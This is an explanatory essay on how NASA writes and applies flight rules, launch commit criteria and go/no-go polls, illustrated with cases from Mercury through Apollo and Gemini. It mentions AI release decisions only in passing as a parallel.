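# NASA flight rules, launch commit criteria and go/no-go polls, and whether AI releases could use them

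## Why NASA decides responses before a mission

NASA decides much of its response to a failure before the failure happens. In the months before a launch, engineers, astronauts and managers agree in writing on the conditions that should stop a countdown, the faults that should end a flight early, and who may give the order. On launch day, much of the work is comparing instrument readings with those agreements. NASA began working this way in Project Mercury, which put the first Americans into space between 1961 and 1963, and continued the practice through the Apollo Moon landings, the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station.

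Keyser (1974) estimated in *Apollo Experience Report* that NASA had analysed about 80 percent of the problems that arose during Apollo flights beforehand and had written down a response. The figure counts minor and serious problems alike, so it is a better measure of how thoroughly NASA prepared than of how much danger the preparation removed. Keyser justifies the preparation by arguing that a team that hesitates because nobody knows who may act can do as much harm as a team that acts wrongly.

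### Little time and thin data

A test pilot who has trouble can usually slow down and return to conditions the aircraft has already handled. Kraft, Hodge and Kranz (1963) pointed out in *Mission Control for Manned Space Flight* that a spacecraft cannot do this, because every flight takes it almost to its design limits. They led flight control for Mercury, the work of monitoring a flight from the ground and recommending or commanding changes to it. They called a decision "real time" if controllers had to make it in anywhere from a few seconds to about an hour.

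One example is a Mercury flight of November 1961 that carried a chimpanzee. The capsule's thrusters, the small jets that keep it pointing the right way, were firing too much, and the fuel would probably have run out before the end of the third orbit. Controllers at the Hawaii tracking station spotted the fault. When the capsule came over California, the flight director in Florida had 12 seconds to order the retrorockets fired, and he did so, slowing the capsule so that it dropped out of orbit.

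Christopher Kraft, NASA's first flight director, was in charge of missions after liftoff but had little information to work with. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he recalled that the best link from the African tracking stations carried 20 words of teletype a minute. More data would not have solved every problem, because even trained people can misread it. NASA once recorded the heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure of a hospital patient who happened to have a heart attack, then played the tape to doctors at its tracking stations as if it came from an astronaut. As Kraft remembered it, none of the doctors recognised the heart attack, and they suggested appendicitis or fright instead.

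Some actions also cannot be undone. Nobody can shut down a solid-fuel rocket once it is burning, and a capsule cannot recover equipment it has jettisoned. Engineers call an event critical if the mission cannot reach its goals without it, and *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* treats such events as especially important when they commit a spacecraft to something irreversible. Apollo's planners placed go/no-go points before the more critical phases of a flight. Keyser defines these as points where the team either commits the vehicle and crew to the next phase or declines to. After a no-go, the crew flies an alternative mission or comes home.

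Also, no one person sees the whole vehicle. In the Apollo control room that Kraft describes in *This Is Mission Control*, one controller followed the stages of the Saturn rocket, another the trajectory, another the options for an early return to Earth, and another the crew's health. Even an expert on a single system can be confidently wrong about it. When the thruster valves on an early Mercury capsule failed to close properly, specialists told Kraft that the propellant was freezing. An instrument on the next spacecraft showed that the valves were overheating. NASA had time to discover this between flights, but a controller would not have had that time during a flight.

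### John Glenn's heat shield

On February 20, 1962, John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, in a Mercury capsule named Friendship 7. Early in the second of his three orbits, a telemetry reading known as Segment 51 indicated that the heat shield had come unlocked. The shield kept the capsule from burning up during reentry. It was supposed to stay locked until just before splashdown, when it would drop about four feet to extend a cushioning landing bag. If the shield had come loose, only the straps of the retropack, the package of retrorockets fastened over it, were holding it on. The flight plan called for the capsule to jettison the retropack once the rockets had fired.

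*Mercury Mission Accomplished*, a chapter of NASA's history of the programme, describes the control centre's reasoning. If Glenn kept the retropack on, its straps might hold the heat shield in place until the air pressure was strong enough to do so. A controller telephoned Maxime Faget, the capsule's chief designer, who thought this would work provided that all the retrorockets had fired. If any had not, Glenn would have to jettison the pack, because the unburnt propellant would ignite in the heat of re-entry.

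Halfway through the last orbit, controllers asked Glenn to set the landing-bag switch to automatic. If a light came on, he would re-enter with the pack attached. No light came on, and he heard nothing bumping when the capsule turned. Controllers still disagreed: the staff who monitored the capsule's systems wanted to jettison the pack, and the staff who processed the data wanted to keep it. By then, one station after another had asked Glenn to check the switch, at first without telling him why. He was finally told to keep the pack. In the flight transcript on Spacelog's *Reentry* page, he asks the Texas station for the reason and hears only that "this is the judgment of Cape Flight".

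On the way down, Glenn saw burning chunks fly past his window and feared they were pieces of the shield, but they came from the retropack. He landed safely. Engineers later examined the capsule, found a loose stem on the switch that indicated the shield's position, and concluded that the signal had been false.

The safe landing does not show that keeping the pack was the right choice, because the shield would have stayed in place without it. The control centre had enough time to decide, with roughly three hours between the first reading and the firing of the retrorockets. But it had not settled how far to trust one sensor against the other evidence, or whose opinion would prevail if the specialists disagreed.

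The accounts disagree on who made the decision. NASA's history says Kraft made it together with Walter Williams, the operations director above him. Time's *The Flight*, a 1962 news report, attributes the final decision to Williams alone. Kraft's 2001 memoir is closer to Time's version. In it, Kraft and his controllers believed the signal was false, Williams overruled them, and Kraft resolved that senior managers would not easily do so again. This is one participant's memory after almost forty years, but the formal arrangements did come to match his resolve. In April 1963, Kraft and colleagues wrote that the operations director had delegated much of his authority, from liftoff through landing, to the flight director.

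NASA was writing mission rules before Glenn's flight. In an oral history, Kranz (1998) recalled that Kraft sent him to Cape Canaveral to write a countdown and some mission rules for Mercury-Redstone 1, an early uncrewed test, when Kranz was two weeks into the job and knew nothing about space. A NASA chronology records the June 1961 publication of prelaunch mission rules for another uncrewed test.

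Kraft said in his lecture that the book of Mission Rules "just came about by evolution". Controllers asked the engineers how each system would behave at the wrong temperature or pressure, and how long it would last in that state. The engineers at first saw no point in the question, because they thought a system either worked or did not. They changed their minds when they saw drafts of what the controllers proposed to do with their hardware. Writing the rules also made them consider how a fault in one system would affect the others, and the rest of the organisation could inspect the plan before a flight. Kraft called the book "probably the smartest thing we ever did". By 1965, according to Time's *Conductor in a Command Post*, it had grown to 300 pages and 882 entries, and every console in the control centre had a copy.

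### Rules, criteria, procedures and polls

Four devices carry most of this advance planning, and people outside NASA tend to run them together.

A *flight rule* is a written, approved statement of what the mission team will do if a specified condition arises in flight. NASA called these "mission rules" during Mercury, Gemini and Apollo. One Apollo 11 rule required the crew to abort if telemetry from the lunar lander was lost early in the powered descent, but to continue if it was lost close to touchdown.

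*Launch commit criteria* are the measured conditions that must hold for a countdown to continue and a rocket to launch. Many concern ordinary things such as the weather. For example, a Shuttle limit that appears alongside NASA's *STS Operational Flight Rules* (1988) required a clear line of sight up to 4,500 feet to help radar pick up the vehicle.

A *crew procedure* is a list of steps for operating equipment. In *Mission Operations Directorate*, Azbell (2011) says that flight rules contain the decision paths, operating limits and criteria for abandoning a mission, while procedures cover how to operate the vehicle's systems. A typical procedure is the shortened checklist in NASA's *Flight Procedures Handbook* for Shuttle crews who must leave orbit quickly, with between two hours 40 minutes and four hours left before the engines must fire. The flight rules specify which failures justify such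 an early return.

In a *go/no-go poll*, the flight director asks each controller in turn whether the mission may proceed to a major step, such as the start of a descent to the Moon. Each controller answers "go" or "no-go" for one area of responsibility. The launch team does the same during a countdown. People decide their answers at the time of the poll, but they have the flight rules and launch commit criteria in front of them, with responses worked out in advance.

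### Who has the authority

The launch director runs the countdown from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida until liftoff, and can hold it (pause it) or scrub it (call off the launch for the day). The flight director in Houston then takes charge. On Apollo and Shuttle missions, this handover customarily happened when the rocket cleared the launch tower, a few seconds into the flight. During Mercury, both the launch and the flight were controlled from Cape Canaveral. Houston took over flight control with Gemini IV in 1965.

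The crew's commander also has powers, which have differed between vehicles. *The Authority of the Space Shuttle Commander*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gave the Shuttle's commander "absolute authority" during flight to do whatever the commander thought necessary to keep order, keep those aboard safe and protect the vehicle, by physical force if need be. In an emergency the commander could also act to protect the people on board before liftoff, while the launch director was still running the countdown. The commander of the International Space Station is more clearly a subordinate. Under the Code's *Space Flight* part, as it stood in July 2026, the flight director directs the mission and the commander carries it out in accordance with the flight rules. The commander may rearrange the crew's day to deal with a contingency or urgent safety work, and refers anything beyond that to the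 ground. Under the same regulation, the official purpose of flight rules is to "minimize the amount of real-time discussion" during a mission.

The Mission Management Team, a group of senior managers above the launch and flight teams, makes the decisions that exceed those teams' authority. Azbell writes that Shuttle controllers routinely replanned the crew's schedule on every mission, but any major change needed this group's approval, and discussing one could take days.

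Writing a rule months ahead gives people time to argue across specialities and rehearse the result in a simulator. Keyser thought answers improvised in flight were less desirable, even when they worked, because they lacked this preparation. But the people writing the rules cannot see what the controllers will see, and they may have imagined the wrong fault. Kraft also warned that planning for every "what if" could make a mission less reliable by adding confusion and complexity, and he found it hard to judge how much planning was enough.

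The question of when a choice made calmly in advance is better than one made on the day also arises outside spaceflight. James Webb, who headed NASA for most of the 1960s, watched Kraft explain how the control centre reached its decisions and wanted the same system in Washington for managing the agency. Kraft admitted in his lecture that he had never been able to build such a system. Companies that release frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, have a similar problem when they try to decide in advance which test results should stop a release.

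## How a flight rule is built and written

NASA's rule books print two kinds of text, the rule and its rationale. The rule is in capital letters under a number and gives a condition, the action to take and any exceptions. It is written for a flight controller who may have less than a minute to find it and act on it. The rationale follows and is often longer. It gives the reasons for each limit, and sometimes the test or meeting that produced it, for an engineer who never met the rule's authors and may need to know years later whether it still makes sense. A line at the foot of the page gives the date, and later editions add a code for the request that changed the wording.

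The action words need fixed meanings too. NASA's *Mission Rules* (1969) for the lunar landing training vehicle, a jet-supported craft in which astronauts practised Moon landings, includes a list of definitions in which "land" means to land without delay on the closest hard surface. "Shutdown" and "engine cutoff" were labelled "ground use only", presumably because obeying either in the air would have caused a crash.

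### Rule 4-64: weather for landing

The Space Shuttle came home as a glider. A crew that dropped out of the clouds and could not see the runway had no engine power with which to climb away and try again. Rule 4-64, "Landing Site Weather Criteria", therefore set the weather that a landing site had to have before controllers could commit a crew to it. The National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules* reprints the version dated May 9, 1988, which runs to nine pages. These are its main limits:

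| Weather | Usual limit | Where the limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | At least 10,000 feet | 8,000 feet with a microwave landing system |
| Visibility | At least 7 statute miles | 5 miles at some abort and emergency sites |
| Crosswind | At most 12 knots | 10 knots at night, or with one auxiliary power unit failed |
| Headwind | At most 25 knots | |
| Tailwind | At most 10 knots | |
| Turbulence | No worse than moderate | No worse than light with one auxiliary power unit failed |

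The ceiling is the height of a cloud layer that covers more than half the sky. The crew needed time below the clouds to find the runway and its guide lights. A microwave landing system, which gives a crew its position by radio, let them hold an accurate path to a lower height before they had to look outside. With that system, a ceiling of 8,000 feet was enough, but a weather reconnaissance aircraft still had to check the approach.

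The visibility limits were a substitute for how far a pilot could see down the steep glide path, which nobody could measure from the ground. Seven miles is the horizontal distance from the runway threshold to the point where the glide path passes through 10,000 feet, and five miles is the distance to the point where it passes through 8,000 feet. The five-mile limit helped at desert and overseas sites where dust or smoke near the surface could lower the visibility measured on the ground while a pilot looking down from above could still see the lights. Controllers could not use it at sites prone to fog.

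The crosswind limit came from simulator flights at NASA's Ames Research Center, where the orbiter became only marginally controllable at a peak crosswind of 12 knots. Tyre wear was also a factor in the limit. A separate limit on gusts, 8 knots above the average wind, came from weather statistics. When the average wind was 17 knots, the peaks reached about 25 knots, which was the headwind limit.

At the go/no-go decision for landing, controllers needed both the current observation and the forecast for the landing time to meet the weather limits. The decision to leave orbit came well over an hour before touchdown, and nobody could reverse it. With both required, a mistaken forecast or a brief break in the clouds could not by itself send a crew into bad weather. The one exception came before launch, when controllers used only the forecast to choose a site for a possible landing five to ten hours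 after liftoff.

The backup runway at a landing site had to meet the same ceiling, visibility, rain and thunderstorm limits as the main one, because forecasters could not guarantee that bad weather over one runway would not reach the other. It did not have to meet the surface wind limits. A crew would switch to it only if the orbiter had too much or too little energy to land on the main runway.

The required distance from thunderstorms depended on how far ahead forecasters had to predict. For a forecast of 90 to 125 minutes, a storm within 30 nautical miles ruled a site out, and much of that distance was an allowance for forecast error. For abort sites that a crew might need within 20 to 40 minutes of launch, the radius was 20 miles. Once the orbiter was descending, it had to stay only five miles from a storm, because by then the crew could do little except pick another runway or turn differently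 onto the approach, and each change used energy that a glider could not replace.

The rule also allowed landings in bad weather when the alternatives were judged more dangerous. If a main engine failed during the climb to orbit, controllers could in some cases send the crew to a landing site whatever the cloud ceiling or visibility there, provided that both of the site's radio navigation aids were working. The alternative was to keep the remaining engines running with their automatic shutdown limits switched off, and NASA considered a blind landing safer. The rule also accepted poor weather at a runway if the only other choice was to ditch in the sea. Cloud that ruled out a landing for a crew with another day in orbit could therefore be acceptable for a crew without one. A controller who knew only the numerical limits in Rule 4-64 would have missed that they depended on the crew's other options.

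### Counting the failures that are left

The rule for a failed auxiliary power unit shows the reasoning behind many flight rules. The orbiter had three of these units, which powered the hydraulics for its control surfaces, brakes and nose-wheel steering. Two units were enough, but the rule immediately lowered the crosswind and turbulence limits when one failed. The rationale was that a second failure would force the orbiter to land on a single unit, with weaker control, braking and steering. The tighter limits kept the weather mild enough for the crew to survive that failure.

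Engineers call a system *fail operational* if it can lose a part and safely carry on with the mission. It is *fail safe* if it can lose a part without damage to the vehicle or injury to the crew, though the mission may have to end. Rule writers work out how many more failures would lead to disaster, and require action while it is still at least one failure away. Suppose a crew has three pumps and needs one working pump to get home. After the first failure, the rule might let the flight continue under restrictions. After the second, it would bring the crew home even if the last pump was running perfectly, because they could not return if that pump failed too.

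NASA's *Crew Transportation Operations Standards* (2015), written for companies that carry astronauts to the space station, applies the same test before liftoff. Under it, launch commit criteria should stop a launch if one further problem could lead to an abort or the loss of the crew or vehicle. A company may proceed only if it has assessed the likelihood and effects of that problem and found the risk acceptable.

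The margin can also be an amount of propellant. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) describes a rule for a Shuttle docked at the space station. The Shuttle had to keep enough propellant to undock in an emergency and return to a main landing site, which might require waiting up to 24 hours for a site to come within reach. If any of the Shuttle's three propellant supplies fell below a set level, the crew was to leave the station.

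Another example used time as the margin. When the Shuttle touched the station, the station's attitude control had to switch off so that its thrusters would not strain the docking mechanism. If the control was still on after 20 seconds, the team sent the command again from a backup source. If it was still on after 65 seconds, the Shuttle's crew opened the latches and backed out.

Rule writers could also accept less margin in one area if they required more in another. Rule 4-64 allowed a night landing on a dry lakebed using a microwave landing system with no backup, but only if the cloud ceiling was at least 20,000 feet. The extra height gave the crew time to correct their path by eye if the system failed, and a lakebed left more room for error than a runway.

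Counting treats failures as independent, but two pumps with the same manufacturing flaw, or in the same cold compartment, may fail together. A team that counts them as two layers of protection then has less protection than it thinks. The count also leaves out how likely each failure is. NASA's standard for commercial crews partly addresses this by calling for the likelihood as well, but someone has to estimate it, often from very few flights.

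Other operators use similar rules. An airline's minimum equipment list, which a regulator must approve, sets out the items that may be out of order when an aircraft departs, usually with conditions and a deadline for repair. Like a flight rule, it takes into account what would still work if something else broke. But it applies at departure, when the aircraft can wait for a mechanic, while a flight rule must also work where nobody can stop to make repairs. *Minimum Equipment Lists, Flight Rules and ... Past, Present and Future* (2012) treats both as safety decisions made in advance, and considers software that would check a Mars crew's plans against the rules when the ground could give little help. Robotic missions already do something similar. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Hayden and Tumer, engineers run a spacecraft's critical commands through a simulation that checks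 them against the flight rules before transmission, and the operations manager must approve any waiver. Some satellites carry rules on board. Earth Observing One, for example, would put itself into a protective mode if its instruments pointed within 30 degrees of the Sun. A computer will apply a limit even if it was badly chosen. The NEAR asteroid probe cut short a healthy engine burn because engineers had set an acceleration limit too low.

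### Volumes, annexes and signatures

By 2005, NASA kept its general rules in four volumes: A for the Shuttle, B for the space station, C for the two together, and D for the Russian Soyuz and Progress craft that visited the station. Each Shuttle flight to the station also had its own annex. For example, NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007) covers mission STS-120, which delivered a new module to the station. In its rule 10A_A2-9, "10A" is the station assembly flight, "A" marks a rule for the Shuttle alone, "2" is the section on flight operations, and "9" is the rule itself, on choosing a landing site.

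Under the first rule in the annex, the annex prevails wherever it conflicts with the general volumes, "as a one flight/one sub-increment waiver to the generic books". NASA expected that some general rules would not fit a particular mission, so it wrote the exceptions down before the flight and applied them only to that mission. Anyone who wanted a different limit had to ask for it while others still had time to object.

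The final STS-120 annex, dated September 25, 2007, lists changes to some 40 rules since the revision of the previous May and gives the change request number for each. The same numbers appear beside the altered text, so readers can trace each change to its request. Every page carries the instruction "Verify that this is the correct version before use." The risk of using an outdated copy was greater when the rules were on paper. NASA's *Apollo 12 Final Flight Mission Rules* came out on September 10, 1969. A revision followed on October 31, two weeks before launch, as a set of loose pages for each holder to insert.

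"Final" versions were sometimes incomplete. The 1988 text of Rule 4-64 refers to "Rule 5-TBD" (to be determined), a rule on engine limits that did not yet have a number. The STS-120 annex has "TBD" where the versions of the three main engines should be.

Four officials approved the 1988 Shuttle rules. Tommy Holloway, head of the flight directors' office, and Eugene Kranz, director of mission operations, ran flight operations. Richard Kohrs and Robert Crippen were deputy directors of the Shuttle programme. So both the people who would apply the rules and those answerable for the vehicle approved them. The preface gave a name, room and telephone number for organisations with comments. For STS-115, a flight shared by the Shuttle and station programmes, NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2006) lists the managers of both programmes.

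NASA's standards for commercial crews also call for the specialists who supplied the data for a limit to review the rule that uses it. They call for the company to track every violation, tell the responsible people and record what else the violation affects. Without this tracking, a team could exceed a limit on several flights and nobody would notice the pattern.

Crew checklists went through a similar process. According to NASA's *Shuttle Crew Operations Manual*, controllers, astronauts and representatives of the customer whose cargo was aboard could file a discrepancy notice against a draft. The checklist's manager recommended an answer, proposed rejections went to smaller meetings for review when needed, and a formal board decided.

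### What the flight director may decide

Under the STS-120 annex, the flight control team runs the mission "within the guidelines and authority" of the Shuttle flight rules. But NASA never assumed that the rules covered everything. Since Apollo, its flight directors have also had a general power to take whatever action they judge necessary for the safety of the crew and the success of the mission. They can use it when no rule fits, or when following a rule would plainly do harm.

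Some rules leave the final decision to judgement. Rule 4-65, which follows the landing weather rule, lists six options, in order of priority, for when the forecast is bad on the day a Shuttle is due home. Controllers first consider the main landing site at the planned time or one orbit later, then earlier the same day, then at its other daily opportunity, then a day late. The fifth option is the secondary landing site. The sixth reads, in full, "Relax weather criteria." The rationale says this would happen in real time if neither site was acceptable, but it gives no figure for how far the limits could be relaxed. An orbiter cannot stay in orbit indefinitely, so the flight director would eventually have to choose the least bad weather available.

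The docking rules that Hayden and Tumer examined have a similar last step. If a required sensor failed during the approach and might recover, the Shuttle was to back away and try again. If the sensor could not be recovered, the crew could continue docking on a "best effort" basis.

The launch criteria of 1988 included a "good sense rule" that gave officials discretion to stop, whereas Rule 4-65 ended with permission to go ahead. Even if the weather broke no limit, the weather officer had to report any other hazard, and the launch director could hold the countdown. The rules differed because a rocket on the pad can wait, but a crew in orbit has to come down.

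Under the commercial crew standards, a company that has accepted a hazard because a flight rule controls it should not change or waive that rule without going back through the hazard's approval process. Otherwise an operator could remove a rule that seemed like a nuisance without knowing that someone else's safety case depended on it.

### Where the rules come from

Many rules start with a systematic search for things that can break, usually through *failure modes and effects analysis*. Engineers list the ways each piece of hardware can fail and work out the worst result of each failure. According to a National Academies account, NASA did this for all Shuttle flight hardware and for the ground equipment connected to it at the launch site. Items whose failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle went into the highest category, Criticality 1. Another method, *fault tree analysis*, starts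 from a disaster and works back through the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Hayden and Tumer follow one hazard from analysis to rule. The space station's solar arrays are large and fragile, and the exhaust from an approaching Shuttle's thrusters could damage them. The station programme and its contractors recorded this in a hazard report and sent it to the directorate that ran missions. The directorate could respond with a procedural step to turn the arrays away, a flight rule to verify that they had turned, and training for the crew to check them before coming within 400 feet. NASA's commercial crew standards also require someone to confirm that, when a hazard is accepted because a rule controls it, that rule is in the book. The people who must carry out a rule should also be able to reject it if it will not work as written.

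A rule also needs a measurement to act on. Hayden and Tumer examined several lost spacecraft and asked what criterion might have prevented the "go" decision that led to each loss. They found that many of the spacecraft lacked the necessary sensors. In other cases the information was on board, but nobody had arranged to use it.

Technical panels use the analysis to set numerical limits. The rationale for Rule 4-64 cites "Entry FTP 42", which refers to the Flight Techniques Panel, where flight controllers, astronauts and engineers settled how to fly each phase of a mission. It also cites a workshop on weather rules that two NASA centres held in October 1987. Eleven other rules refer to 4-64, so any change the panel made to a ceiling or wind limit also affected the choice of landing sites, the plans for extra days in orbit and the decision to launch.

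An analyst can show that a rule is correct, but it takes a simulation to test whether a controller can find, understand and apply it in time. Simulations also reveal conditions that no rule covers, as Kranz's team learned two weeks before the first Moon landing.

### The Apollo 11 computer alarms

Kranz was to be the flight director for the landing. In early July 1969 his controllers practised the descent in Houston with astronauts in a simulator. Richard Koos, who ran the simulations, had his staff set off an alarm in the lunar module's guidance computer. The alarm appeared only as a numerical code. Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer, did not know what it meant, and the mission rules did not explain it. He could find nothing else obviously wrong, but an unexplained fault in the computer that was flying the spacecraft seemed reason enough to stop. He called for an abort, and Kranz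 ordered it.

At the debriefing, Koos told them that they should have landed. The alarm meant that the computer had more work than it could finish and was dropping the less important jobs. It was still steering, firing the thrusters and updating the crew's displays. Kranz later said Koos also reminded them that they had aborted on one indication of trouble, when they were supposed to have two separate ones.

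An unnecessary abort would have given up the landing and made the crew fire the ascent engine in mid-descent, a manoeuvre with its own dangers. Kranz told Bales to find out what every possible program alarm meant. Bales worked with Jack Garman, a 24-year-old engineer who supported him from a back room, and with programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory that had written the software. They sorted the alarm codes into those that required an abort and those that allowed the crew to continue as long as the computer kept doing its essential work. The first group went into the mission rules. Garman also wrote his own list by hand and kept it at his console.

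On July 20, a little over five minutes into the real descent, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin reported a 1202 program alarm. They were more than 30,000 feet above the Moon, and Armstrong asked Houston for a reading on it. Garman recognised the code from his list and told Bales that it was tolerable as long as it did not keep coming back. Bales checked that the guidance data still looked right and told Kranz they were go. Charles Duke, the astronaut who spoke to the crew, told them so less than half a minute after the alarm.

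The 1202 alarm came back. At about 3,000 feet a different code, 1201, appeared, and Bales said it was the same type and gave another "go". The computer raised five alarms in under five minutes. Each time, it restarted and resumed the important jobs where it had left off, and Armstrong landed.

Engineers later traced the overload to the rendezvous radar, which the crew had left on in case they had to abort. A mismatch between two electrical supplies made it send the computer meaningless signals that took up more than a tenth of its time. Nobody in the July simulation had anticipated this, and no rule mentioned it. The list worked anyway because Bales and Garman had sorted the alarms by what the computer could still do, so they did not need to know what had overloaded it. If the rule had named particular causes, they would have had to search for the cause during the descent.

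The team was also lucky that Koos chose a computer alarm for one of the last rehearsals, and that they got it wrong while there was still time to write a rule. Bales had called an abort the last time he faced such an alarm without a list, and on the real descent he had only seconds to respond to the same kind of code.

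## What happened when flight rules met real failures

Bales and Garman had a list that covered their alarm, and the mission continued. On other flights, the applicable rule required giving up the mission or depended on an instrument that turned out to be wrong. NASA's *Final Flight Mission Rules Apollo 14* (1970) calls the rules "preplanned decisions", but on the six flights below, from 1965 to 1985, crews and controllers still had to do some reasoning, in anywhere from a second to several hours.

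### Gemini 8 and Apollo 13: missions cut short

On March 16, 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking in space, joining their Gemini 8 capsule to an uncrewed Agena, a rocket stage that NASA had put into orbit as a target. Less than half an hour later, the joined craft began to roll. The crew had been advised that if the Agena's attitude control went wild, they should turn it off by command and steer with the capsule. As NASA recounts, Armstrong stopped the roll with the capsule's thrusters, but it began again while they were out of radio contact with the ground. He then noticed that those thrusters had less than 30 percent of their propellant left, which suggested that the fault was in the capsule.

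When Armstrong undocked, the capsule spun faster because the Agena's mass no longer slowed it. According to NASA, it reached about one revolution per second. The crew shut down the manoeuvring thrusters, one of which had stuck on, and stopped the spin with the 16 re-entry thrusters, a separate set in the nose. This used 75 percent of the re-entry thrusters' fuel. NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini VIII* attributes the early end of the mission to an electrical short in the control system.

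The capsule dropped its other thrusters before re-entry, so only the re-entry thrusters could keep the heat shield facing the right way. The mission rules therefore required an early return once the crew had activated both rings of re-entry thrusters and used a significant amount of their propellant. Controllers in Houston applied the rule, and the capsule came down in the western Pacific about three hours after the spin stopped. The mission was meant to last three days but ended after less than 11 hours, and Scott never made his planned spacewalk.

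The rule settled whether to stay in orbit, but it didn't help Armstrong stop the spin. He had minutes at most to do that, and the advice he had been given pointed to the wrong vehicle. Whether to stay was a harder decision than it may now seem. The capsule was under control and the crew had identified the bad thruster, so someone keen to save the mission could have made a reasonable case for carrying on. But one control system had failed and most of the fuel for its backup was gone. NASA had decided before the flight that this was too little margin, when a successful docking or the loss of a planned spacewalk couldn't yet influence the decision.

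The Apollo 13 rule was just as easy to apply, but it covered much less of what went wrong. On April 13, 1970, when the crew were about 200,000 miles from Earth, an oxygen tank burst in the service module, which held the spacecraft's main engine and power supply. The burst knocked out two of the three fuel cells that generated electricity by combining hydrogen and oxygen. According to Sky at Night Magazine's *How Mission Control saved Apollo 13*, Kranz was just handing over to the next flight director, Glynn Lunney.

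The mission rules did not allow a Moon landing after such a loss. NASA's *Flight Mission Rule Rationale Document* (1970), written for Apollo 14, explains that a crew should stay on a path that would loop them back to Earth, rather than spend time in lunar orbit, if one more failure could be catastrophic or if the spacecraft could not maintain a safe power level of 40 amps. So the landing was off as soon as controllers believed their instruments.

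Then the other oxygen tank began to leak. According to NASA, its pressure drifted down towards 200 pounds per square inch, and everyone knew that at that point the oxygen would run out and the last fuel cell would fail. About an hour after the bang, Lunney's team was turning to the lunar module as a lifeboat. The rules had no plan for keeping three people alive for almost four days in a craft built to support two people for about two days.

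Some earlier work still helped. The Apollo 9 crew had fired a lunar module's descent engine while it was docked to the command module, and Apollo 13 used the same arrangement to get home. Edgar Mitchell, who would fly on Apollo 14, knew the lander exceptionally well. He recalled in an interview in *Landing at Fra Mauro* (Jones, 1995) that he spent the emergency in a simulator, working out procedures for controllers to radio to the crew. Engineers also had to work out how to restart the cold command module for re-entry, which NASA says they did in three days instead of the usual three months. They feared that condensation would short-circuit the instruments, but insulation added after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 prevented short circuits.

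The crew splashed down on April 17, and NASA set up a review board the same day. The board traced the burst to damage the tank had suffered before launch. Flight rules could not have revealed that damage, and they settled only one of the many questions that followed from it. They immediately ruled out a Moon landing, so nobody had to argue about that while the oxygen was leaking.

### Apollo 14: no radar at 20,000 feet

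On February 5, 1971, Apollo 14 came within about a minute and a half of having to abort its landing. Rule 5-89 required an abort if the lunar module's radar had supplied no data by 10,000 feet above the surface. Until the radar locked on, the guidance computer could only estimate the lander's height from its movements since its last known position, and small errors in that position could throw the estimate off by thousands of feet.

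The rule also covered late radar lock-on. The crew could continue if the computer was accepting the radar data and its height estimate was within 1,000 feet of the radar's. If the gap was larger, they were to attempt a manual landing using the backup guidance system. If the computer was still not accepting the data 60 seconds after lock-on, they were to abort.

The radar problem came from an earlier repair. Before the descent, controllers noticed that the computer was registering the abort switch as pressed when nobody had touched it. Engineers later suspected a stray piece of solder. During the landing, the false signal could have made the computer drop the lower half of the lander and fire the ascent engine. According to *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a team on the ground took less than two hours to write and check a routine that made the computer ignore the signal. Mitchell typed it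 in during the first minutes of the descent. As far as Jones could establish, the change also left the radar in a short-range mode, in which it would not have locked on until about 3,500 feet from the ground.

Mitchell expected radar data by 30,000 feet. In Jones's transcript, Mitchell reads out 32,000 feet and says the data should come very soon. Forty-two seconds later he was urging the radar to lock on. Just over two minutes after the 32,000-foot reading, Houston asked the crew to pull out the radar's circuit breaker and push it back in, an idea from flight controller Dick Thorson. Alan Shepard, the commander, did it within ten seconds, and 22 seconds later a warning light went out. Houston looked at the data and told the crew to accept it, and Mitchell said it had been close.

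Accounts differ on how close the crew came to 10,000 feet without radar data. Mitchell remembered the radar locking on at about 18,000 feet, while *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* puts the update at about 21,000. The heights in the transcript suggest that the crew would have reached 10,000 feet roughly 90 seconds after the light went out. They landed about six minutes after the light went out.

Mitchell also recalled that the radar data hardly changed the computer's figures. The lander had been on a good path all along, so an abort would have ended a landing that was going well. But nobody could have known that without the radar, so this near miss is poor evidence that the limit was wrong. The limit also left controllers time to try any fix they liked above 10,000 feet, and they knew exactly when they would have to stop.

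Normally a single switch started an abort, but the repair had disabled it. Mitchell thought the crew would have needed perhaps half a dozen steps instead, some of them at the moment when the lander had to separate and turn. Rule 5-89 was based on comparing the danger of landing without radar with the danger of a normal abort. An abort was more difficult on this flight, and two hours was not long to work out how that affected every rule that called for an abort.

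### Gemini 6 and Apollo 16: rules set aside

On December 12, 1965, Walter Schirra and Thomas Stafford were in Gemini 6, on top of a Titan II rocket, when its engines lit and then stopped about 1.5 seconds later. NASA's *Liftoff* (1965) attributes the shutdown to the faulty release of an umbilical plug that connected the rocket to the pad. The plug was supposed to pull out as the rocket rose, starting the mission clock in the cockpit. It dropped out early, so the clock started while the rocket was still on the pad.

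According to Spaceflight Histories, the mission rules treated the running clock as a sign of liftoff, so the crew was supposed to eject. If a fully fuelled rocket had risen even an inch and then lost thrust, it would have dropped back onto the pad with nothing holding it down, and it could have toppled and exploded. Schirra had felt no movement, and he knew what a liftoff felt like from his Mercury flight in 1962. He had a second or two to decide, and he did not pull the ejection handle.

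Ejecting was dangerous and would have damaged the capsule. NASA would probably also have missed the first rendezvous between two crewed spacecraft, because the target, Gemini 7, had been in orbit since December 4 on a 14-day flight. Drew Ex Machina's *Rendezvous in Space* (2015) describes workers inspecting and repairing the launch pad as soon as Gemini 7 had left it, so that Gemini 6 could follow. Because Schirra and Stafford did not eject, they could fly the same capsule and rocket three days later, and they made the rendezvous. In the meantime, engineers found a dust cap that someone had left inside one of the engines, which would have stopped the launch even if the plug had stayed in.

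The Apollo 14 rules dealt with this kind of false alarm more carefully. They normally required two cues before a crew aborted. While the rocket was still on or near the pad, the official on the ground who could request an abort was to look for physical signs such as an explosion, uncontrollable tilting or downward motion. Schirra had one cue for liftoff, the clock, and his own senses contradicted it.

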